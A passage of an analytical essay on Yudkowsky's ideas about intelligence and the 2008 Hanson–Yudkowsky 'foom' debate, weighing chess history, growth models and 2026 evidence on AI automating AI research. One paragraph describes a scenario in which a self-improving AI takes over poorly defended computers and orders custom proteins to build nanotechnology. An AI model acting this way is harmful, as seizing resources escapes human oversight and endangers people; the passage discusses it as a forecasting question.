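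Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence differs from random noise. He offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people. Chess illustrates the basic idea, because if you could always predict Kasparov's next move, you could play as well as he does by making that move yourself.

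This reasoning explains why people who warn about AI often decline to say exactly how it would defeat humanity. They think they can foresee the result but not the moves. In chess, though, the forecaster already knows Kasparov's goal, that it conflicts with his opponent's, and that the rules limit what he can do. Yudkowsky (2015) makes the point about rules himself in *Cognitive uncontainability*, where he notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI that acts in the wider world has no such limit, which makes it more dangerous but also makes the contest less like chess. Anyone who predicts that it would win has to argue first that it would have a conflicting goal and enough means to pursue it.

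### Deep Blue under the 2008 definition

Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover machines, people and even natural selection, which he regarded as a process that finds good designs without thinking. He called any such process an optimisation process. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes to measure its strength by how small a target it hits. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the process prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

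Optimisation power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

The LessWrong reference page *Optimization* gives a value of 19.9 bits for an outcome when only one in a million is as good or better. In a chess position with 32 legal moves of which only one avoids defeat, a player who finds that move achieves 5 bits. Finding the only good move ten times in a row would take 50 bits.

In "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization", published on October 28, 2008, Yudkowsky added that an intelligence should hit its targets in many different domains, and do so without using enormous resources. He suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard toward victory better than almost anyone alive but could do practically nothing else, so by this definition it had little general intelligence.

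In 1999 Yudkowsky had judged Deep Blue by how it chose its moves, but his later definition measures intelligence by results. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), which adopted the definition, says that performance matters more than how a system achieves it, and lists brute-force calculation among the methods that make no difference. Yudkowsky still thought Deep Blue was not very intelligent, but for a better reason. The new definition also answers Robert Bradbury's old objection that much human skill is automatic, because it allows automatic skill to count.

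Hanson rejected the division by resources. "This really won't do," he wrote in the comments on Overcoming Bias. He suggested using an economist's production function, which describes how output on a task changes with each input, such as time, memory or money. He thought the hard part was deciding which inputs or features to count as a system's intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that economists can rely on markets to value outputs, while an AI has to work out for itself what a hypothesis or a new drug is worth. He added that intelligent systems often find a new route to a goal and drop the intermediate steps an economist would have measured. Hanson answered that this did not justify the division by resources.

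Another reader gave a counterexample. Suppose a supercomputer thinks at the level of a nine-year-old, and a phone thinks at the level of an eight-year-old with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the phone scores far higher when ability is divided by resources. Chess has since produced a similar result. A phone that uses a few watts can now beat any grandmaster, whose brain uses about 20 watts, so Kasparov has lost the energy efficiency advantage he had over Deep Blue. Under Yudkowsky's definition, his remaining advantage over a chess program is the range of other things he can do.

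The companion site to his 2025 book repeats this part of the argument in a less absolute form. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* says that people are immensely more general than Deep Blue, but that generality comes in degrees and people aren't fully general either. For example, they can't learn to play chess as well as the best machines.

### The chess evidence in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn his expectation of a runaway AI into a question that evidence could help answer. He asked how much a mind gains by working to improve itself, and described the possible answers using *k* from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the reaction grows, and if it is far above 1, the pile explodes. Yudkowsky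 applied the same three cases to an AI that uses its improvements to improve itself further, and thought the explosive one was likely.

The main argument for the first case is that problems get harder faster than computers get better. If each step forward takes twice as much computing as the last, a self-improving machine soon stalls. Chess seems to fit this, because programs tend to gain a roughly constant number of Elo points each time their computers double in speed. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. If a doubling adds 60 points, then, ignoring draws, it multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41, so four times the speed doubles the odds. The returns can look poor or respectable depending on whether one measures rating points or odds of winning, and neither measures how well a chess program would do at designing a better one.

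Yudkowsky also discussed Kasparov's 1999 internet game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day for each move, discussed it on a forum with advice from several young experts, and decided by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The result suggested to Yudkowsky that more brains are a poor substitute for a better one, contrary to critics who expected humanity's combined efforts to keep pace with any single AI.

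Yudkowsky notes in a footnote to the paper that he had learned Kasparov was reading the World's forum during the game. This weakens the evidence considerably, because Kasparov could follow his opponents' thinking while they could not follow his. The game was also much closer than the individual voters' ratings would suggest. A club player rated 1,600 would expect to score about one point in a thousand games against Kasparov, yet the team held out for four months and reached an endgame that he found very difficult. Discussion and expert advice had evidently made the team far stronger than most of its members. One could cite the same game as evidence that well-organised groups can come close to an exceptional individual.

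The paper also compares the few positions Kasparov could examine in a second with Deep Blue's search, which it puts at "two billion moves per second". That is ten times the usual figure of 200 million positions, and Campbell and colleagues measured an average of only 126 million. Even with all 480 chips running at top speed and no time lost coordinating them, Deep Blue could have examined only about 1.2 billion positions a second. Correcting the error hardly affects the argument. At three positions a second, Kasparov examined one for every 42 million that Deep Blue did, yet the match was nearly even.

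The comparison counts only the positions that Kasparov was conscious of, and leaves out everything his brain did without his noticing. So it may not show that the human brain has a vastly better method, or that an AI with a similar method and a computer's speed would be far ahead of people. Drew McDermott raised this problem in an article about the match, asking how anyone knows that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second. Hardly anyone believes that they do, but recognising a promising position may take a great deal of unconscious calculation. By Moravec's estimate, the brain does about thirty times as much computing as an ordinary computer would have needed to match Deep Blue. Kasparov made very good use of the few positions he consciously considered, but he may not have used less computing than Deep Blue.

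Yudkowsky's example of a better program on an ordinary desktop computer was Deep Rybka 3, released in 2008. It was rated about 3,200 on lists of chess programs, some 400 points above the best human players. Those lists rest mostly on games between machines, so the exact lead is uncertain, but nobody doubted that the program was stronger. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a similar example in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They put Deep Blue at about 1.5 trillion instructions a second and Deep Junior, which drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, at 15 billion. If those figures are right, programmers had cut the computing needed to play at Kasparov's level by a factor of 100 in six years.

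These programs could only play chess, and Yudkowsky treated this as a limit on what they could show. Deep Rybka 3 played better than its programmer, but it could not help him write Deep Rybka 4. Chess can show how ability in one domain responds to hardware and human ingenuity, but it does not measure *k*, because a machine must be able to do research before it can reinvest anything.

### Better programs or faster computers?

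If software matters more than hardware, a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer should beat a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. People who expect sudden progress in AI like this comparison because a project can copy a better program in minutes but needs years and factories to get much faster chips.

Let *S* be the number of Elo points gained from ten years of better software and *H* the number gained from ten years of better hardware. Compared with the old program on the old computer, the modern program on the old computer is stronger by *S*, and the old program on the modern computer is stronger by *H*. In this imaginary match, the modern program is expected to win only if *S* is larger than *H*.

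Katja Grace estimated both shares in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for MIRI. She collected historical performance figures for chess, Go, factoring large numbers and other problems, and tried to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better algorithms. Across these areas, better algorithms contributed between 50 and 100 percent as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates of the hardware share were very noisy but consistent with about half.

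On those figures, a program gains 500 points in ten years, *S* and *H* are both near 250, and the imaginary match is about even. Grace's data therefore show that software mattered a lot, but not that it mattered more than hardware. She also found that progress was fairly smooth from year to year, which gives little support to the view that one clever idea will produce a sudden leap.

Moravec had put more weight on hardware. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributes the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas, several other improvements, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. That is about 23 doublings, which at 60 points each would add about 1,400 points, roughly the gap between a club player and Kasparov. The calculation is crude because the value of a doubling varies with the level of play, but it suggests that speed could have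 produced much of the improvement up to 1997, even if software became more important afterwards.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by hippke on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a more direct measurement. ("Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task, but nobody has written a good enough program.) In the experiment, hippke kept the program the same (Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016), reduced the computing it was allowed for each move, and measured how much its rating fell. He then worked out which past computers would have run it at each speed.

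Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. At the speed of a good personal computer from 1997, it still reached about 3,000, so it would have been the favourite against Kasparov even without a supercomputer. It fell to his level only at the speed of a 486 processor from 1994, which ran fewer than 100 million instructions a second. Moravec thought an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions a second to match Deep Blue, at least 30,000 times as many. This ratio is very rough because Deep Blue's chips were built only for chess, but it shows how much computing the machine used to make up for weaknesses in its program.

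The post's own estimate of the software gain is smaller, at two orders of magnitude in computing or ten years in time, because it compares Stockfish with older programs for ordinary computers and not with Deep Blue. Ordinary computers reached Kasparov's level around 2004 with that year's programs, so about twelve years of further programming, from 2004 to 2016, were worth about as much as ten years of hardware. That is close to Grace's even split. The estimate shows only that the modern program would have a fair chance in the imaginary match, not that it would win.

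The test is incomplete because it ran a new program at old speeds but not an old program at new speeds. Programmers also write for the computers they have, so some of the improvements in Stockfish may help only when the machine can search deeply, and some older programs may waste the extra speed of a modern computer. According to the post, chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. For those programs, the contributions of software and hardware can't be separated, since the better software would have been of little use without the faster hardware. The same problem comes up in the wider dispute about computing power and AI.

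### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky often illustrates his view of intelligence with a line that has a mouse far to the left, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot and Albert Einstein almost touching, and a long stretch to the right of them both. Most people, he says, picture a much shorter scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that because all people have nearly the same genes and the same kind of brain, the differences between them should be small compared with the difference between any person and a chimpanzee.

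In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he therefore warned that AI might appear to make a sharp jump merely because people think of the idiot and Einstein as far apart. A machine that improved at a steady rate would spend a long time below human level, pass through the whole human range quickly, and keep going. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) also presents the idea as a claim about how AI progress will look, and compares it with the history of games.

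Chess does not fit the prediction. According to *Chess and Informatics*, programs first beat club players in the 1960s, won a game against a master in 1978, earned a master's rating in 1981 and beat grandmasters in 1988. Machines therefore took about thirty years to get from club level to Deep Blue's victory, and sixteen of those years to get from master to champion. Go programs took about as long to get from beginner level in the 1980s to the first win against a top professional in an even match in 2016.

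More recent tasks look different. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested a few people on it. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. The best language models of the time scored about 7 percent. Google's Minerva passed the student in 2022 with 50 percent, and several models passed the medallist in 2024.

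| Task | Level at the start | Level at the end | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Club player, 1960s | World champion, 1997 | About 30 years |
| Chess | Master, 1981 | World champion, 1997 | 16 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1980s | Top professional, 2016 | About 30 years |
| MATH problems | Doctoral student, 2022 | Olympiad gold medallist, 2024 | About 2 years |
| Programming contests | Average contestant, 2022 | Ahead of every team at the university world finals, 2025 | About 3½ years |

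These rows are not strictly comparable. The average entrant in a programming contest is already a skilled programmer, so the last row covers a narrower range than the first. AI companies were also increasing the computing used to train their leading models about fourfold each year, or two doublings. At that rate, 20 doublings take ten years, compared with thirty years at one doubling every eighteen months. Faster investment alone could therefore account for much of the difference between chess and the newer tasks. The rest may be due to better methods, or to language models having learned a good deal of mathematics and programming from text before anyone tested them.

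A single system can cross the range faster still. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and went from random moves to superhuman play within hours. But its designers relied on decades of research and very powerful hardware, so the field as a whole took much longer.

Slate Star Codex suggests why people might differ so much at chess even if their brains are nearly the same. In its analogy, a girl has a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Evolution may have so specialized our brains for other purposes that we play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Small differences between brains could then produce large differences in chess skill, and the long crossing time would reflect how badly suited people are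 to chess.

This means the claim that people are close together in general intelligence could still be true, but it is less useful for forecasting. Mathematics and programming are as foreign to our evolutionary past as chess, yet machines crossed the human range in both within a few years. A forecaster estimating how long the next task will take learns more from the growth of investment and the available training data than from the idea that all human brains are alike.

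Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the line was mainly about how much room there is above Einstein, not how many years the crossing would take. Chess supports that point. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600, so a player at Kasparov's peak of about 2,850 would expect to score little more than one point in a hundred games against them. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* uses chess as proof that there is a level of play people cannot reach unaided.

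How much room there is to improve on human performance depends on the task. AI Impacts compares chess with tic-tac-toe, which almost everyone learns to play perfectly as a child, and with tasks so hard that no intelligence could do them well. Before chess programs surpassed people, many strong players would have wrongly guessed that the champion was close to perfect. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that human scientists or generals are near the limit, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit lies or how much a machine could achieve by approaching it.

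Defending him this way also means giving up part of what Yudkowsky said. In his 2008 chapter, he told readers to expect an apparent jump, which is a claim about time. Chess and Go are evidence against that claim, while the newer tasks support it. The general systems of 2026 can't be placed at a single point on his line, because they surpass most specialists in some subjects and still fail at tasks that an ordinary office worker can do.

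### Mr. Humman's rating

Yudkowsky turned the argument about room at the top into a 2025 short story, "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect". Its main character, Mr. Humman, is an amateur chess player who thinks he is near the top of the game. A woman named Tessa tries to persuade him that other players could be far better. He objects that chess is infinitely complex, so a single number such as an Elo rating can't measure a player's skill. Tessa answers that a better player gains small advantages over many moves, and that these add up.

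Her answer is sound, and a simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose two players each make 40 moves, and we score each pair of moves by how much better one player's move was than the other's. The stronger player's average lead is a fifth of the scores' standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely they vary). The stronger player makes the better move only 58 percent of the time, so someone who watched a few moves might see hardly any difference between the two. Over the game, though, the expected lead grows 40-fold, while the random variation grows only by the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If the total score decides the game, the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time.

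A more serious critic than Mr. Humman would accept that Elo ratings work and ask whether anything similar exists outside chess. Ratings predict results well because both players have the same pieces, see the whole board, want opposite things and play thousands of games under fixed rules. None of these conditions holds for a company, an army or a research group. It may lose to a less intelligent rival that has more money or better information, and it often has to wait for an experiment or a delivery before further thinking is useful. Tessa shows that somebody can be much better than Mr. Humman at a game he believes he has nearly mastered. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how much a similar advantage in intelligence would help against the rest of the world.

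## The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about a sudden jump in AI ability

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They debated the subject again in 2011, live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on self-improvement. Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a jump in which one AI goes from modest ability to far beyond everyone else within weeks or hours. Neither man gave a date for it. They argued about how AI would come about, and readers can now check several of their claims, although nobody has yet built the machine they had in mind.

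### A basement or an economy

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In his scenario, a small team would add a few deep insights of its own to published research and write a program that could reprogram itself. The program would not need much hardware. In 2008 he had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps on one from 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". Once the AI was improving itself, it could rent more computers or take over poorly defended ones on the internet. It might then work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins by email and use them to build nanotechnology.

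Hanson expected AI to develop much as other industries do. He pictured many developers selling to customers, following common standards and adopting one another's improvements. The industry might grow extremely fast, but he didn't expect any single project to get far ahead. He thought an AI's ability would come mainly from "content", the facts, skills and routines it had accumulated, and less from "architecture", its general design. He also thought copies of human brains running on computers, which he called "ems", were slightly more likely to arrive first than AI that people had programmed.

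Hanson thought that within a century the world economy might begin to grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. He accepted that Yudkowsky could be right and was glad somebody was working on the possibility, but he considered it unlikely.

Hanson's first example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to make tools that would help it make better tools, and he foresaw many of the tools people use today. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming unusually productive. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left their designers' brains unchanged, so the feedback loop was too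 weak to produce a sudden jump in ability.

### Can improvement feed on itself?

Yudkowsky's main argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection worked on animal brains with roughly constant force for hundreds of millions of years, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate.
2. Human brains then stayed almost the same for ten thousand years, while the knowledge they produced grew roughly exponentially.
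3. In both periods the improver itself hardly changed. Better brains did not redesign natural selection, and scientists could not rewrite their own neurons.
4. An AI that can rewrite its own methods of thinking does not have this limit, because each improvement also makes it better at finding the next.
5. Its progress should therefore either run out quickly or explode. Growth at a pace that people could comfortably follow would require an unlikely coincidence.

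He illustrated the fourth step with a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After 20 years, an owner who spends the interest has received $200, while one who reinvests it at the same rate has earned about $573. The spender's total grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, but the reinvestor's grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives an exponential curve. Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. He quoted his own question from 1996 about what happens when computers do the research and said it now sounded "horrifyingly naive", but he still believed the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked.

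He also gave examples of self-improvement loops that stall. If a programmer runs an optimising compiler on its own code, the compiler becomes faster once and then stops improving. Eurisko, the program he had once taken as a model for his seed AI, improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress.

Hanson replied that economies contain dozens of loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and that together these usually produce ordinary exponential growth. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other, and ignores the other factors and diminishing returns, can build a model in which growth becomes infinite. He counted only three great accelerations in human history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. In the last two, the pioneers gained an advantage, but others copied them.

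Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether chips would have improved on the same schedule if, from 1970 onwards, their designers had been programs running on the latest chips. Hanson pointed to an economic model he had built in which machines do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that it made workers cheaper but left out minds that think faster than ours. The objection was sound, since a model that omits faster minds cannot show that they would make little difference. But Yudkowsky's argument depended on how strong the feedback would be when programs improve the technology they run on, and he had no measurements of that either.

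Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large the jump had to be. Hanson estimated that the AI would have to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week to go from being unimportant to taking over the world, which is 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected programmers to need some years to bring an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. He added that even a jump lasting two years would support his argument. Hanson replied that if other people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

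### The growth condition

The strength of the loop is the *k* of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes leads it to *k* further improvements of the same size. If it starts with one improvement, the total after *n* rounds is

Total = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ

If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) and the AI stalls, but if *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

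| *k* | Improvements in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 | Stops at 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 | Stops at 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | Grows by 1 each round |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | Each round's gain doubles about every 7 rounds |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 | Each round's gain doubles every round |

The table does not show how long a round takes, which can matter more than *k* itself. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, so the reaction needed about 1,155 rounds to double. That took two minutes, because a few of the neutrons emerged late and stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second. With the same *k* but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, far too fast for anyone to intervene.

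An AI that needs a new chip factory for every round might take three years per round. With *k* at 1.1, its rate of improvement would double in about 22 years. If it only had to rewrite its software, and each rewrite took a day, the rate would double in about a week. Yudkowsky expected the first large gains to come from software rewrites.

Yudkowsky called his three cases an intelligence fizzle, an intelligence combustion and an intelligence explosion. In the second, *k* is only slightly above 1, and AI speeds up the economy without any single system contributing more than a small part of the total progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.

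The formula also treats *k* as constant, but under Hanson's argument about diminishing returns, it would fall as the easy improvements ran out. Suppose *k* is 1.5 in the first round and falls by 10% in each round after that. The gains grow through the fourth round, which yields 2.7 times the original improvement, and then shrink. The total stays below 20 times the original improvement, so early acceleration doesn't establish that an explosion will follow.

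### Chimpanzees and the genome

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about *k* in human evolution. People and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their ancestors separated only about five million years ago. He thought that was too little time for evolution to have built much new machinery in the brain. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has nearly all the same parts, yet only people have gone to the moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference, and that natural selection had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He admitted that the evidence only lightly suggested a sudden threshold, because five million years is enough time for many small changes to add up.

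Hanson answered that a fourfold difference in size was far too little to establish anything about diminishing returns. He thought the decisive change was probably the ability to pass on culture, after which people spent perhaps a million years accumulating the knowledge that makes them so powerful now. One such change had occurred, but Yudkowsky's story needed more. Yudkowsky replied that exposure to human culture was not enough without a human brain. His example was Kanzi, an ape whom researchers raised among people. Kanzi picked up a surprising amount of what they tried to teach his mother, but he did not become a scientist.

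The two explanations are compatible. A small change in the brain may have let people learn from one another, and the learning then took a very long time. An AI that can read could absorb much of the accumulated knowledge in months. That is a good reason to expect rapid progress, but it gives little reason to expect a single project to get far ahead of the others, because its rivals' AIs can read the same books.

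At Jane Street, Yudkowsky added an argument from the size of the genome:

1. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information.
2. At least 90 percent of it is probably junk, which leaves no more than 75 megabytes for the whole body.
3. The brain's design must therefore be simpler than a large piece of commercial software such as Windows Vista.
4. So researchers probably need about ten more major insights to build a mind, and certainly not a thousand.

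Hanson compared a mind to New York. Planners could easily lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from its millions of people and the particular things they do. He also questioned whether a handful of insights could make an AI powerful enough. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would multiply that power by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough.

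The last step of the genome argument is its weakest. Seventy-five megabytes would hold about a hundred long novels, which is enough for thousands of separate details, so the genome's size does not imply ten big ideas. The genome also specifies a brain that can learn, but does not contain what an adult has learned. Similarly, a language model's training program is short, but the trained network can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Yudkowsky was right that the design of a learner could be small, though most of what makes it useful would have to come from outside that design, as Hanson argued.

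### Scoring the claims

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one simple design learn many subjects? | A few deep principles, but not neural networks | Many parts and a great deal of stored knowledge | Yes, and closer to Yudkowsky |
| Does AI need vast computing power and data? | No | Yes | Favours Hanson |
| Who builds the leading systems? | Perhaps a small team | A large industry | Favours Hanson |
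| How far does the leader get ahead? | Very far | Not far | Favours Hanson so far |
| Which comes first, AI or copied brains? | AI | Copied brains, by a little | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Does AI affect the economy before it is fully general? | Not necessarily | Yes | Favours Hanson |
| Will AI research by AI set off a local jump? | Yes | Probably not | Undecided |

Both men rejected simple general designs, which turned out to work. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not." In a 2008 post he listed ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. He granted that copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually, but he didn't say the same of the supercomputer approach, which is close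 to the one AI companies followed.

Hanson was further off than Yudkowsky. He wrote that the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". He admired Cyc, a project in which Lenat, Eurisko's author, had people enter common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly all of Cyc as bogus. A 2023 comparison of the two men's predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, reports that Cyc has about 25 million such entries and that modern systems don't need them.

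Yudkowsky also argued that a machine could not do a job like biological research as people do it unless it could learn many other jobs too. This claim has held up fairly well, since the systems that now write software and help with research are general ones. But narrow programs have done more than he suggested. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the shapes of most proteins, though it can do little else. Yudkowsky had imagined this as one of the feats of an AI already undergoing an intelligence explosion.

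**Computing power and data.** AlexNet was the image-recognition program behind the breakthrough of 2012. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that its most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, not a new algorithm. This code let its designers train a much larger network in about a week. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI for the figure that training computing power grows fourfold each year. At that rate, it multiplies roughly 270 million times in fourteen years.

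Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right, because his claim about desktop computers concerned what is possible, and it isn't refuted if ordinary people fail to achieve it. But forecasters need to know what actual researchers will do. One reader of the comparison defended him, and thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending today's chips. Nobody can test this, but in chess, where researchers could measure both, software and hardware contributed about equally.

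Hanson also has the better record on data. Language models depend on human writing, and Google's PaLM 2 report credits more authors for the data than for the architecture. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without any human games.

The leading AI companies have budgets of billions of dollars, and even the small companies don't work as Yudkowsky imagined. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites Keen Technologies, a start-up whose hardware is modest by the field's standards. Its single workstation would have been faster than every supercomputer of 2008, at least in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky said he could not rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware, but he did not expect one.

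**The leader's advantage.** In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower. Epoch had found in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was equal to roughly four months of progress. On November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer model had already about drawn level.

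A shared index can hide differences between models, however. When Epoch's staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Companies also keep stronger models in-house, so a public score would not reveal a secret lead. Yudkowsky had raised the issue of secrecy at Jane Street. Hanson said that firms try to keep their methods secret but they leak, and Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency manages to keep its methods secret.

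Leaks and publications have so far kept the companies close in ability. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that improvements would stay inside the project that made them, because the designs of the day were incompatible. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as those of cars and computers had.

Yudkowsky was partly right on a narrower point, that AIs could not easily trade thoughts. He wrote that if two AIs had each learned about apples, they would hold their thoughts in different languages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this against him, because engineers can attach an image system to a language model, or average the internal numbers of two networks with sensible results. Several readers objected that averaging generally works only when the two networks share their early training. Companies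 also usually train a new model from scratch instead of merging old ones. One AI can learn from another's written answers, but that is closer to teaching than to copying a thought.

Nobody has made a working copy of a human brain, while AI has advanced a great deal. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because Hanson had put the chance of brain copies arriving first at not much better than even.

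**Economic effects.** Hanson described AI developers with real customers, and AI companies now have them, although their systems still fail at many ordinary jobs. The trade in AI chips alone is enormous. Yudkowsky's scenario did not require such an industry, because an AI could remain unimportant until shortly before it took over, but he never said there would not be one. Hanson's larger economic prediction has not come true. In a 1998 paper, he predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year once machines could replace workers. It still grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

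### AI that does AI research

The most important claim in the debate is still unresolved, but there is now some evidence that bears on it. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

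This does not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research, because people choose which tasks to hand over and still do much of the longer work themselves. In Epoch's tests, none of the six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates. Its test is whether progress would keep accelerating with no additional computers or human researchers, which is Yudkowsky's condition applied to software. It also separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how cheaply AI does them. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes ten times faster,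 and a cheaper or quicker AI would not raise that figure unless it also took over some of the remaining tenth.

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. The limited data suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent one. The evidence on computing power is mixed, because researchers need it to test their ideas and nobody knows how fast that need will grow. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, according to an Epoch analysis that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites. A brain in a basement would have to do without such experiments or learn much more from each one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among those who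 think that diminishing returns or other fundamental limits will prevent a sudden leap.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky described some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is good at many tasks but poor at improving itself, then use huge amounts of hardware to raise it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He thought this was unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree". In another, which he said should not happen at all, the programmers keep going until the mind is somewhat smarter than the smartest people, and there is still no intelligence explosion.

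The first fairly describes the years since 2012, though AI ability is so uneven that "average" hardly applies. The second may be under way in some subjects. But Yudkowsky expected the steepest part of the jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as its makers could, and AI systems have only begun to do much of the research on their successors. If they reach that point and progress stays gradual and spread among many companies, he will have been wrong about the main question.

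### How other people have judged the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did slightly better, though a reader who weighs the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The test for each claim is whose followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years after the debate. By that test, Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and brain copies, and Hanson did better on the sharing of content and improvements and on the need for computing power. The paper leaves the value of human knowledge undecided but leans towards Hanson. Grading a single long document guards against cherry-picking, but the comparison skims some parts of the debate and covers only claims that events had tested by 2023.

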